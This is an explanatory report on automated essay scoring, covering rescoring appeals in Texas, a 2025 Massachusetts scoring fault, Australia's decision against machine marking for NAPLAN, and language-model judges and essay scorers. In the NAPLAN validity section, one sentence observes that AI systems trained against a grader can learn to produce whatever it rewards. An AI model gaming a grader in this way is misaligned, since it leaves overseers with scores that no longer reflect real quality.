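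Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reported a larger correction in September 2026, which gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils, roughly twice as many as gained from rescoring requests that year. The answers were short text entries, in which a pupil types a number, a word or a phrase, and the agency said the engine had scored none of them. Content experts found the missing credit in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, 1.7% of which gained credit. The correction raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

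### How selection affects the success rate

Districts choose which answers to send, and they have a reason to choose carefully because each request that doesn't improve the score carries a $50 charge, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, a guide for school officials. An agency official told Alpine's superintendent that districts typically appeal only when a change is reasonably likely. The agency never lowers a score on appeal, so the figures record a rescoring that would have lowered one as "no change".

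Suppose an essay deserves a 6 out of 10, and any scoring of it, by a person or a machine, gives 5 a quarter of the time, 6 half the time and 7 a quarter of the time. The scores are right on average. Now suppose a school has many such essays and sends some for an independent second scoring.

| Essays the school sends | Second score higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 31% | 38% | 31% |
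| All except those first scored 7 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Only those first scored 5 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Between 31% and 75% of the requests succeed, depending on the school's choice, even though the first scores were neither harsh nor lenient overall. Dallas's totals of 43% and 35% are toward the bottom of this range.

In the real data, a random sample from 2024, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score on 46% of essays. If those differences were split evenly between too high and too low, human rescoring would have raised about 23% of the ideas scores and lowered about 23%. A second pair of human readers would have disagreed with the first pair about as often as the engine did. An appeal success rate of a fifth or a third is therefore not evidence that the engine scores worse than people do.

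Because scores can only rise on appeal, the process also favours districts that use it. In the example, a school that sent a random selection of essays would gain an average of 0.38 points per essay from noise alone. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 incurred the charge, districts paid about $2.6 million, or some $190 for each score that rose. For comparison, the agency told The Austin Chronicle that it had saved about $9.8 million by hiring almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most families have low incomes, doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a rescore.

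### Third grade in 2025

The Dallas results are much harder to attribute to noise. The district sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on the ten-point essay scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted.

Careful selection alone probably doesn't explain the high success rate, because Dallas also chose which tests to have rescored in its other grades, and only about 30% of those rose. Four-point increases are also too large to be ordinary disagreement. In 2024, even two-point gaps between the engine and human readers were uncommon on either part of the essay score.

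The agency told Alpine's superintendent that scores changed because of the scoring scale and "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". That variability should affect every grade, so it does not explain why third grade differed. The agency does not appear to have published a specific explanation.

The engine might have fitted that year's third-grade essay question badly. Or a fixed rule might have given zeros to essays that deserved points, since an essay worth four points would then gain all four when rescored. In 2024, such zeros were most common in third grade. Both ideas are guesses, but the agency could check them quickly if it sorted the raised scores by how each essay was first scored. It could also compare machine and human scores in the random sample for that question, as it did for 2024.

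### Human and machine scores among the successful appeals

Of the scores raised on appeal in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. People scored 28% of all written answers in 2024. If their share was similar in 2026, human scores were overrepresented among the successful appeals, which might suggest that people make more mistakes than the engine.

That conclusion depends on the share of all requests that concerned human scores, which the state has not reported. The next table applies three possible values for that share to the 64,489 requests.

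| Requests that concerned human scores | Human scores raised on appeal | Machine scores raised on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 30% | 17% |
| 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 55% | 16% | 27% |

The same 58% and 42% can thus make people look worse than the engine, equally good, or better.

The comparison would be unfair even with the missing figure, because the Texas Education Agency sends many of the hardest answers to human scorers. A second human scorer is more likely to give such an answer a different score, even if the first scorers did nothing wrong.

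The agency could get around this with data it already has. Because of the random audit, chance alone determined whether a person or the engine gave the score of record for answers that the engine scored with high confidence. The agency could count how many scores per thousand later rose on appeal in each group. As long as districts did not know who had scored which answer, their choices about what to appeal would affect both groups alike, and a clear difference would be evidence of how the engine's scoring compares with people's. The comparison would still slightly favour human scores, because the people who rescore the answers have the same training as the people who scored them first.

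### A blind rescoring of a random sample

A better design would have the agency draw answers at random instead of letting districts choose them. Some of the answers would have been scored first by people and some by the engine. New readers would rescore them without knowing the first score or where it came from, and could lower a score as well as raise it. The average change would show whether the first scores were too harsh, and the spread of the changes would show how inconsistent the scoring was.

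This would take few essays. If individual changes have a standard deviation of two points, 2,000 essays from each source would give each average change a standard error of about 0.045 points. The total of 4,000 essays equals about 6% of the requests districts made in 2026.

The random audit already provides some of the evidence needed, but it doesn't show how a second set of human readers would score the same essays, and it can't show whether people are more generous when they rescore on appeal. A reader who knows that a school has challenged a score, and that the score can only go up, may give the pupil the benefit of the doubt. The agency doesn't say in its published descriptions of the process whether the new reader sees the first score.

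To measure that effect, the agency could slip unchallenged essays into the rescoring queue. If scores rose on 25% of the unchallenged essays and 30% of the challenged ones, most successful appeals would reflect ordinary variation between readings. If scores rose on only 5% of the unchallenged essays, the districts would be finding real errors.

### Small errors near a pass mark

Thomas Jefferson High School submitted 59 pupils' tests for rescoring in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven pupils went from failing to passing in English, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results worried him but were not decisive evidence against automated scoring. He added that small differences in scores could still decide whether a pupil passes or a school gets a higher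 rating.

A problem at the agency kept Arlington's rescored tests out of the school ratings published in August 2025. When the agency included them in December, six schools received a better overall rating, according to Arlington ISD (2025).

How much a second scoring helps depends on how close the first score is to the pass mark. As an illustration, suppose that a test has 60 points, that pupils' true scores are spread evenly over the scale, and that scoring errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.5$ points. If a pupil's first score is $d$ points from the pass mark, the chance that the true score is on the other side is

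$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. Averaging in a second, independent scoring reduces that chance.

| Distance of first score from the pass mark | Chance of a wrong decision, one scoring | Chance with two scorings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 25% |
| 1 point | 25% | 19% |
| 2 points | 9% | 8% |
| 3 points | 2.3% | 2.2% |

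Scoring every test twice would reduce wrong decisions from 2.0% of pupils to 1.4%. About 98% of that improvement would come from the 7% of pupils whose first score is within two points of the cutoff. For the other pupils, a second scoring would almost never change the decision.

Testing researchers call the selective approach targeted double scoring. In 2009, Finkelman, Darby and Nering proposed a two-stage method that reserves further readings for test takers whose performance level is in doubt after the first stage. Sinharay and colleagues later used decision theory to weigh the cost of another reading against the cost of a wrong decision. If a reading costs $c$ and a wrong decision costs $L$, a second reading is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than $c/L$. If a wrong decision costs 50 times as much as a reading, the second reading must lower that chance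 by more than two percentage points. In the example, a pupil one point from the mark would get a second reading, and a pupil two points away would not.

This reasoning applies equally to pupils just above the passing mark, whom Texas's automatic rescoring leaves out. An agency that does not want to take a pass away can give wrong fails more weight than wrong passes in the calculation.

The automatic rescoring could also yield better evidence than the appeals, because a rule picks the essays instead of districts guessing which scores will rise. Districts receive a report showing the original and new scores of each automatically rescored essay, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Additional STAAR Reports*. If the state combined these reports, counted the scores that a new reader would have lowered, and separated human from machine first scores, it could estimate how often first scores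 are too low or too high for pupils close to the next level.

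## Massachusetts: the 2025 scoring error that a teacher noticed

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test did not fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays. She thought one score was off by a point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

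Boston.com reported the error that September in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. MCAS is the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System, the state's tests. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) said a technical issue had led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, investigated and made sure the affected essays were rescored. DESE said the problem was resolved by early August, before the official results came out.

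The disputes in Texas mostly involved large numbers of scores that a second reader might have changed. In Massachusetts very few scores were wrong, but a single error could be large. The reading and writing test for third and fourth grade has 44 points, according to *Using MCAS Early Release Data*, a state training presentation (Cullen and Kelley, 2025). A pupil who wrongly lost six points lost 14% of the total.

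The state's figures appear inconsistent. DESE said the error changed the scores of one or two students per affected district on average, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district, and no student writes more than two. Perhaps the average was per school, or the new scores often matched the old ones.

### What the state disclosed about the cause

DESE called the cause a "temporary technical issue" and did not say whether the fault was in the scoring engine, the software that delivers essays to it, or the software that reports the scores.

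The fault occurred in 2025, the first year that Cognia used new platforms for testing, scoring and reporting. Its subcontractor, Measurement Incorporated, scored the essays with an engine called Project Essay Grade. Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes these arrangements because Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests for grades 3 to 8 and, unless the report notes otherwise, the same procedures. DESE did not connect the fault to the change of platforms, though such a change is a likely time for technical faults.

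According to the same document, the engine sends an essay to a person if it is too long, contains unreadable characters, runs out of processing time or causes a system error. But if the essay field arrives empty, the engine assigns the code for a blank answer and no person checks it. A good essay could therefore get a zero without anyone reading it if a fault lost its text on the way to the engine. This is only a possibility, and it would not explain the two Lowell scores that were off by a point or two, though those could be ordinary disagreements between readers.

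Outsiders have long complained that testing companies disclose little about their errors. Education Week (2003) covered a report on testing mistakes, including one that gave wrong scores to roughly 250,000 pupils in six states. The report described the industry as "shrouded in secrecy", but an executive at the publisher Houghton Mifflin replied that everything in the industry was very visible. In Massachusetts, the public knows how many essays the fault affected, but not which check should have caught it.

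### Two accounts of the human check

DESE told Boston.com that people also score 10% of the machine-scored essays to compare the results. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* gives the same figure for grades 3 to 8. In tenth grade, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education describe the 10% differently. In their account, the engine's score is the score of record for the 90% of essays on which it is most confident. Expert readers score the other 10%, and their scores replace the engine's. They add that this design "yields no paired human–machine scores", so their report gives no agreement figures for live essays.

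If the 10% was a random sample, dozens of the wrongly scored essays should also have had a human score, and comparing the two could have revealed the error. If it was the tenth with the lowest confidence, people saw a wrongly scored essay only when the engine had low confidence in its score. Even then, the reader would have given the essay a sound score without anyone learning that the engine had failed. The public accounts do not establish which method Massachusetts used. The Texas Education Agency avoids this ambiguity by evaluating its engine on a random sample, separate from the essays it routes to people because of low confidence.

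### Why the averages looked normal

The wrong scores made up 0.19% of the total. Even if every affected essay had lost six points, the average score would have fallen by only

$$\frac{1{,}400}{750{,}000}\times 6 = 0.011 \text{ points}.$$

If essay scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an illustrative figure), the fault would change the SMD between machine and human scores by 0.007. Measurement Incorporated used a limit of 0.15 to approve its models, and reaching it would take about 28,000 such errors.

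Exact agreement would fall by at most 0.19 percentage points. QWK is more sensitive to large errors because one six-point error counts as much as 36 one-point errors. Under the same assumptions, a QWK of 0.80 would drop to about 0.785, still well above the usual minimum. A supervisor could easily mistake that drop for normal variation.

The tests the engine passed before the season did not catch the fault either. Each model had to score about 280 to 313 held-back essays from earlier field tests. At an error rate of 0.19%, a sample of 290 essays has only a 42% chance of including at least one error. If the fault arose in the live system, it would not have affected the field-test scores.

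Smaller groups of essays can reveal more if the errors cluster in them. The state's reading and writing tests have twelve essay questions, so each question would have about 62,500 essays if the total of 750,000 covers all twelve. The table assumes 20 equal days of scoring and a loss of six points per error.

| Where all 1,400 errors occur | Essays in that group | Share with errors | Fall in the average | Change in SMD |
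|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole test | 750,000 | 0.19% | 0.011 points | 0.007 |
| On one question | 62,500 | 2.2% | 0.13 points | 0.09 |
| On one day | 37,500 | 3.7% | 0.22 points | 0.15 |
| On one question on one day | 3,125 | 45% | 2.7 points | 1.8 |

A fault limited to one question would still pass the SMD test. A daily control chart could detect the one-day fault, because averages of 37,500 essays vary little by chance, but it would miss the same errors if they were scattered over the season. A breakdown by district would not have helped much, because ten bad scores in a district with 2,000 essays lower its average by only 0.03 points.

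If many of the affected essays got zeros, counting zeros would have been a better check. A machine-assigned zero on a 200-word essay is suspicious by itself, especially if the pupil did well on the multiple-choice questions. Measurement Incorporated could send every such essay to a human reader without waiting for average scores to change.

Large changes in average scores attract attention, whether or not the scoring is at fault. *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that New York state officials investigated after average reading scores in grades 3 to 5 fell steeply. They found no calculation or process errors and did not identify a specific cause.

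### How many essays an audit must include

If a fraction $p$ of scores are wrong, the chance that $n$ independent random readings include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1{,}400/750{,}000$, a random sample of about 1,600 essays, or one in 470, has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample of this size would contain three of the errors on average, and a random 10% sample would contain about 140.

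Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of the essays may not be enough for the accuracy that high-stakes results require. A random 10% sample is far more than enough to find a fault of this size, but not to correct every error, since about 1,260 of the 1,400 errors would be in essays that nobody read.

The readings also have to be independent. Suppose the fault affected 70 essays in each of 20 batches of 100. An auditor who read 1,600 essays from all over the state would probably find some of them. An auditor who read 16 whole batches, also 1,600 essays, would have only a 4% chance of picking one of the bad batches. After the Lowell discovery, DESE reported a second look at score distributions in randomly selected batches, which has the same weakness. It could confirm that the selected batches looked normal but could easily miss a fault in a few others, or one bad score in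 each of many.

An audit should also compare the human score with the score that the school will receive. If the engine scores an essay correctly and later software replaces that score with a zero, comparing the human score with the engine's score will not reveal the error. The teacher in Lowell compared the essay with the reported score, so the check covered every step from the pupil's typing to the results file.

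### Acting on a single large difference

An audit sample can contain serious errors that nobody acts on. Suppose people read 1,600 random essays and three have six-point errors. Those three change the average difference between human and machine scores by 0.011 points, which is less than half the average's standard error of about 0.024 points at a QWK of 0.80. A manager who receives only summary statistics will see no sign of a serious fault.

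Someone therefore has to look at individual cases. One workable rule would be to investigate every audited essay on which the human and machine scores differ by four or more points. If ordinary differences follow a normal distribution, a 10% sample would produce about 17 of these by chance, and a fault that took six points from each affected essay would add about 140. Large differences are probably more common in real scores than in a normal distribution, but investigating even several hundred cases would be little work compared with the 75,000 readings in the sample.

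The investigation must also go beyond the essay itself. Ordinary adjudication ends with a settled score, which makes sense when two raters disagree about a borderline essay. When a six-point essay gets a zero, reviewers need to find out why and which other essays had the same problem. The report from Lowell concerned a few essays, and Cognia's investigation of it led to the correction of about 1,400.

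### If an audit finds no errors

A clean audit does not prove that there are no errors, but it does limit how common they can be. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of $n$ clean readings satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$ this gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, $n$ random readings without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

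| Random readings with no error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that 750,000 essays could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7,500 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 1,400 |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 300 |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | 30 |

An "error" here has to be something a reader can recognise, such as a score that is wrong by four points or more. If every one-point disagreement counted, every audit would find errors. The limit also applies only to the group of essays that was sampled. Clean readings from the low-confidence tenth would not be evidence about the other nine-tenths, and 1,600 clean readings from the whole state would not rule out a fault that gave every essay in one small school the wrong score.

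### What schools could check, and who was left out

The teacher reported the error in mid-July, before the formal discrepancy period, when districts can report problems with preliminary results. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) sets that period for 6–11 August, which included only four working days, and rules out later reports. DESE described the discovery as a product of the discrepancy period, which is partly true because the state had given schools early access to the scores and to many of the essays. Cullen and Kelley gave schools missing results, wrong student numbers and wrong participation records as examples of discrepancies, but did not ask teachers to judge whether essay scores were reasonable.

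Review by schools can be very effective at catching a fault that affects many pupils. The state released about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8, so perhaps 700 of the affected essays were available to read. If staff noticed and reported only one bad score in 200, the chance of at least one report would be 97%. A pupil with an isolated error, however, would have only a one in 200 chance of a correction.

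Schools could not check the other half of the essays in those grades this way. Pupils also depended on someone at their school having access to the data and time to read essays in the summer. Parents could not easily check the scores themselves, because DESE told schools not to share the early results outside their organisations. Schools also have little reason to report a score that is too high, as with Texas's paid appeals.

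In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang, a Massachusetts parent, objected that the 1,400 errors were only the obvious and discoverable ones. That is a fair criticism of any count that begins with a complaint. Kang's demand that people score all the essays is harder to support from this case. Human scoring would remove the engine's own mistakes, but a technical fault can also lose an essay before a person reads it or change the score afterwards.

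### Changes for 2026 and 2027

DESE does not appear to have announced a change to the human check for 2026. No heading in its *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026 mentions one. In November 2026, DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* still stated that people check "a percentage" of the answers, without giving the figure or explaining how the state chooses which answers to check.

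According to Massachusetts DESE's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026), a new results website for families opened with preliminary scores on 14 August, four days after the period for reporting discrepancies had closed. Opening it a week or two earlier would have let parents report problems in time for the official results.

From spring 2027, pupils in grades 3 to 5 will write two shorter "extended responses" instead of essays. The state will still use both people and machines to score these, but it will not release individual pupils' answers, so teachers in these grades will no longer be able to check a score they doubt against what the pupil wrote. Teachers in grades 6 to 8 and 10 will still be able to read pupils' essays on questions that the state makes public.

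## Australia: high agreement and a decision against machine marking

Australia debated machine scoring before deciding whether to use it, whereas Texas and Massachusetts debated it after they had introduced it. Australia's national test, NAPLAN (the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy), assesses pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 every year, and pupils write a story or a persuasive essay as part of it. Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz report in *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, written for the Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which oversees the test, that marking about 900,000 of these scripts took several months. ACARA wanted schools to have the results in three weeks, early enough to help teachers.

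iTnews' *How Australia plans to mark NAPLAN with cognitive computing* gave 2017 as the starting date. By late 2017 the plan was more cautious, as RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Fact file* (2017) explains. In 2018 a person and an engine would both mark every essay that pupils wrote online. If the scores matched, education ministers could later let the engine do most of the marking, with people also marking 10% of the essays as a check. ACARA would refit the engine every year on about 1,000 marked essays, because the topic changes.

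### Four engines, one essay question

The evidence for the plan came mainly from ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015). Pupils from all four year levels had typed answers to one persuasive question in a 2012 pilot, and two separate groups of markers had scored each essay on ten criteria. ACARA gave four companies 1,014 essays with both sets of scores, then 339 more without scores. Their scoring engines were Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, Pacific Metrics' CRASE and MetaMetrics' Lexile Writing Analyzer. These are the correlations on the 339 test essays.

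| Criterion | Between the two markers | Between an engine and a marker, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 0.83 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Text structure | 0.81 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Ideas | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Persuasive devices | 0.74 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Cohesion | 0.67 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Paragraphing | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Punctuation | 0.77 | 0.64–0.77 |
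| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |

ACARA concluded that all four engines agreed with the markers as well as the markers agreed with each other, with every difference within overlapping confidence intervals. This is true except for one engine's punctuation scores, which were clearly worse than a second marker's, and another engine's vocabulary scores, which were clearly better.

The results for total scores are harder to interpret. QWK was 0.79 between the two markers and ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for the engines. But in the other 1,014 essays, the two markers' totals correlated at 0.92 and had similar averages and spreads, so QWK should have been about that high too. ACARA does not explain the difference.

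### Where the markers limited the machine

Markers agreed with each other least on cohesion, and agreement for the engines was also among the lowest on that criterion. Measurement Incorporated warned in the technical report ACARA published alongside the evaluation that poor agreement between people usually means poor agreement with the engine. ETS gives the same warning. The company got better results when it compared the engine with the average of the two markers, which contains less noise.

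MetaMetrics also used the markers' average, and its engine correlated with that average at 0.80 for cohesion and 0.74 for punctuation. Given how often the markers disagreed, a perfect engine would have reached about 0.90 for cohesion and 0.93 for punctuation. Noise in the human scores therefore explains much of the low correlation for cohesion, while the low correlation for punctuation was mostly due to the engine.

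### Perelman's critique

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed machine marking, commissioned a review from Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) called ACARA's study "so methodologically flawed and so massively incomplete" that it could not justify using a scoring engine, even alongside a human marker.

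The criticism of the sample is convincing. ACARA had tested one persuasive question and no stories, and had not shown that the pupils were typical of the country. Its 339 test essays were too few to check whether the engines favoured some groups of pupils, as e-rater had on the GRE. Perelman also asked whether the engines would do as well if younger and older pupils had separate questions, since essay length alone distinguished the year levels.

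The average essay length rose from 118 words in Year 3 to 371 in Year 9, and the median score rose from 19 to 33 out of 48. If the year groups were equal in size, scores from a program that used only a pupil's year, giving everyone in that year the same score, would correlate with the human totals at about 0.6.

Perelman also found a clear error in ACARA's account of a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. ACARA had written that every engine agreed with human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other. But MetaMetrics' engine had done worse than the humans on nearly every set of essays, as the company acknowledged in ACARA's technical report.

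Perelman also found it bizarre that MetaMetrics' engine could score "ideas" without knowing the question. This objection was weaker, because the company had fitted a separate model to the NAPLAN essays for each criterion, although ACARA's summary had described the engine as needing no training.

### ACARA's answer

Stanley Rabinowitz, ACARA's general manager of assessment, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that the trial with 339 essays was a "proof of concept" for a much larger one. He said an independent advisory group had found the evaluation technically sound, although the group's published member list included an ACARA manager. Rabinowitz accepted that a scoring engine does not understand essays, but argued that it could mark them as if it understood them.

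The larger study tested CRASE on more than 11,000 essays written for eight persuasive and four narrative questions. Lazendic and colleagues applied three limits to each of the ten criteria on each question, making 120 comparisons per limit.

| Limit | Comparisons within the limit |
|---|---|
| SMD no more than 0.15 | 117 of 120 |
| Exact agreement no more than 5 points below that of two people | 104 of 120 |
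| QWK no more than 0.10 below that of two people | 113 of 120 |

One narrative question produced four of the seven QWK failures. The markers had found it hard to mark, so poor human scoring was again a likely cause.

Total scores typically correlated at 0.86 between two human markers and 0.85 between a human marker and the engine. Both figures are lower than the 0.92 in the earlier trial, probably in part because each question now covered three year levels instead of four. But the engine still agreed with the human markers about as closely as they agreed with each other, and they were all experienced. In a normal year, up to 30% of NAPLAN markers are novices.

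This study answered the objections about stories and separate questions, but not the one about fairness, because its samples were too small to compare groups of pupils and excluded very remote schools. It also did not examine whether machine marking would change how teachers teach writing, which ACARA had promised in 2015 to investigate.

### The ministers' decision

In September 2017, the Education Council, made up of the federal, state and territory education ministers, gave in-principle support to marking by both a person and a computer (The Armidale Express, 2017). Before the council's December meeting, the New South Wales minister publicly opposed the plan and said ACARA's explanation had not convinced him (The Border Mail, 2017).

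At that meeting the council decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing. The council's chair, Susan Close, made the decision public in a statement in late January 2018, according to the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018). The statement, which the teachers' union IEU quoted at length, gave little explanation. It said education systems had been considering whether such technology was appropriate, and that further research would inform any change of position. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* described the decision as an attempt to allay concerns after calls from teachers' groups. The ministers did not publicly conclude that the engine was inaccurate.

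The decision also ended the plan for double marking in 2018, which is the hardest part to defend. According to The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*, Rabinowitz had promised that a person would mark every essay and that the computer's scores would serve as a comparison. Lazendic and colleagues had asked for a study with essays from the real test and enough pupils to compare groups, and double marking could have supplied both. The ministers called for more research but cancelled the best opportunity to do it. ACARA could still have run an engine on essays that people had already marked, without reporting its scores.

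People still mark the essays. *Writing marker information*, from the Victorian curriculum authority (VCAA), invites applications to mark about 300,000 scripts in 2027. The delay that ACARA wanted to remove is shorter but remains. ACARA (2026) planned to give schools their preliminary results by the end of April, except for writing results, which would be available from June. The ministers have since debated moving in the opposite direction, by returning Year 5 writing to pen and paper by 2028, as 4BC's *NAPLAN U-Turn* reported in November 2026.

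New Zealand decided to use machine marking. *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, from the country's qualifications authority, NZQA, credits machine marking and other improvements with returning results about four weeks sooner in 2025. People check many of the scores, especially those close to the pass mark.

### Agreement without validity

Perelman's most important argument is that machine scores based on features that merely accompany good writing can agree closely with human scores without being valid. A score is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. This argument does not depend on flaws in ACARA's study.

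MetaMetrics' basic Lexile measure uses a few statistics about vocabulary, adjusted for how much the pupil wrote, and takes no account of the question. In an earlier study, these statistics accounted for 90% of the variance in human scores after a correction for marker noise. On the NAPLAN essays, the measure reached a QWK of 0.88 with the markers' average total, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the company chose the boundaries between scores on the same essays. The company's full engine, which uses many more features, reached 0.92. A measure that does not assess whether a pupil has answered the question therefore came close to the full engine and far exceeded the usual threshold of 0.70.

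This may not matter if a government only wants to know the average standard of writing in each state, and pupils write as they did when the developers fitted the engine. It matters much more once pupils adapt to the engine, and the agreement figures may barely change. Suppose an engine scores essays by length alone, and length correlates at 0.80 with the human score. A tenth of pupils then learn to write one standard deviation more without writing any better, which raises each of their scores by 0.8 standard deviations, or about seven of NAPLAN's 48 points. The correlation across all pupils drops only to 0.77, and the SMD is 0.08, well within the usual limit. Schools would have a motive to teach this because their results appear on a public website. Similarly, AI systems trained to score well with a grader can learn to produce whatever it rewards.

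A change in which pupils take the test, or in how they take it, can break the link even if no one tries to exploit it. In one set of models, CRASE counted "cst" for "cat" as a spelling error, whereas human markers could excuse it as a typing slip. If more pupils took the test on devices that are awkward to type on, such an engine would count more spelling errors even if pupils could spell as well as before.

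The problem is most serious when people treat a score as evidence of reasoning. Perelman quotes a 2010 paper by developers at ETS, Pearson and elsewhere, who conceded that engines were not good at judging the logic of an argument or whether its ideas were well founded. Language models can now assess an argument far more directly, but the engines that ACARA tried inferred a score for "ideas" from features such as word sequences, topic coverage and sentence complexity. Australian schools use the separate criterion scores to decide what to teach, so a low score for ideas might lead a teacher to work on reasoning when the cause was plain vocabulary. CRASE's ten scores also correlated with one another more closely than the human ones did, so they gave teachers less information about each skill.

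Engines have also overrated essays written to mislead them, which was an argument for keeping a human reader, as the GRE did.

### Do people do any better?

Defenders of machine marking reply that human markers rely on the same surface features and are less consistent. John Hattie, an education researcher at the University of Melbourne, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that people wrongly believe humans mark on content, and that computers are five to six times more accurate. ACARA's studies do not support that number, because they found that the engines agreed with a human marker about as closely as another human marker would.

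The rest of the reply has better evidence. The human scores for different criteria were also closely correlated, mostly in the upper 0.70s. ACARA's *Review of the NAPLAN writing marking rubrics* (2020) found signs that markers commonly use scoring patterns, so they may not be judging each criterion separately. In the larger CRASE study, researchers altered 46 essays in ways they expected to earn undeserved points. The engine's score rose by more than the normal margin for 11 of them and fell for one, while expert markers raised ten and lowered four. The alterations therefore misled people too, although some of the markers' changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, which an engine does not have.

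Still, measuring agreement cannot detect a weakness that people and engines share. Measuring consistency cannot either, since a program that counts words is perfectly consistent. A person who is too impressed by long words can usually still notice that an argument makes no sense, but the engines of 2017 could not do this reliably.

ACARA could have tested part of the defenders' case with essays it already had. Each pupil in the larger study wrote two essays, so researchers could have checked whether the engine's score or a marker's score on one better predicted the human score on the other. Bridgeman ran a similar test for the GRE. To find out whether people and engines overvalue the same things, ACARA would have needed evidence from outside the marking, such as teachers' assessments of how well the same pupils argued over a year.

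## Language-model judges that refer uncertain cases to people

A language-model judge usually works from written instructions, whereas a scoring engine learns from human-scored essays. To compare two chatbots, a developer gives the judge a user's question and both answers, asks which answer is better, and records the reply, "A" or "B". The developer can also show the judge a single answer and ask whether it is correct or what score it earns on a rubric.

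Language-model judges are cheap enough to grade a million answers, but they have known biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that they may favour the answer they see first, the longer answer, or an answer from their own family of models. One safeguard is to let the judge abstain (give no verdict) when its estimated confidence is too low. The case can then go to a stronger judge or to a person.

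### Language models as essay scorers

Language models also score essays, so researchers can compare them directly with scoring engines. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared by August 2025. Most agreement figures (QWK or correlations) were between 0.30 and 0.80, though QWK ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. In one study, adding example essays to the instructions raised QWK from −0.10 to 0.32 for Google's Bard and from 0.14 to 0.53 for ChatGPT. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the studies used different measures and some reported only their best result. Many studies also gave too little evidence of how reliable the human scores were, so unreliable human scoring could explain a low figure.

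Most of those studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 models with publicly available weights on 1,000 American school essays. The best reached a QWK of 0.604, compared with 0.745 between two people. On the first 50 essays, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. The strongest models may now agree with a person about as well as another person would, but with so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

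Automated scoring can exceed even 0.745. Rangel and Davalos cite models fitted to human scores that reach 0.78 to 0.80 on the same collection of essays, and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that agreement between two people can understate what a machine could achieve.

Results are better in mathematics, where answers leave less room for judgement. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.951 for GPT-5 on school mathematics answers, mostly scored from 0 to 4.

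The 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested on all the essays gave 97% of their scores between 2 and 4 on a six-point scale, compared with 85% for people. Essays that people had given a 6 averaged only 4.0 from the models, whose scores also depended much less on length than people's did. A small human-scored sample could largely correct the models' scores. Using 100 such essays, the researchers fitted a formula that combined the three best models' average score with the essay's length, which raised QWK to 0.758. But length alone, fitted in the same way, reached 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models alone. Part of the gain therefore comes from copying the raters' preference for long essays, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result matters.

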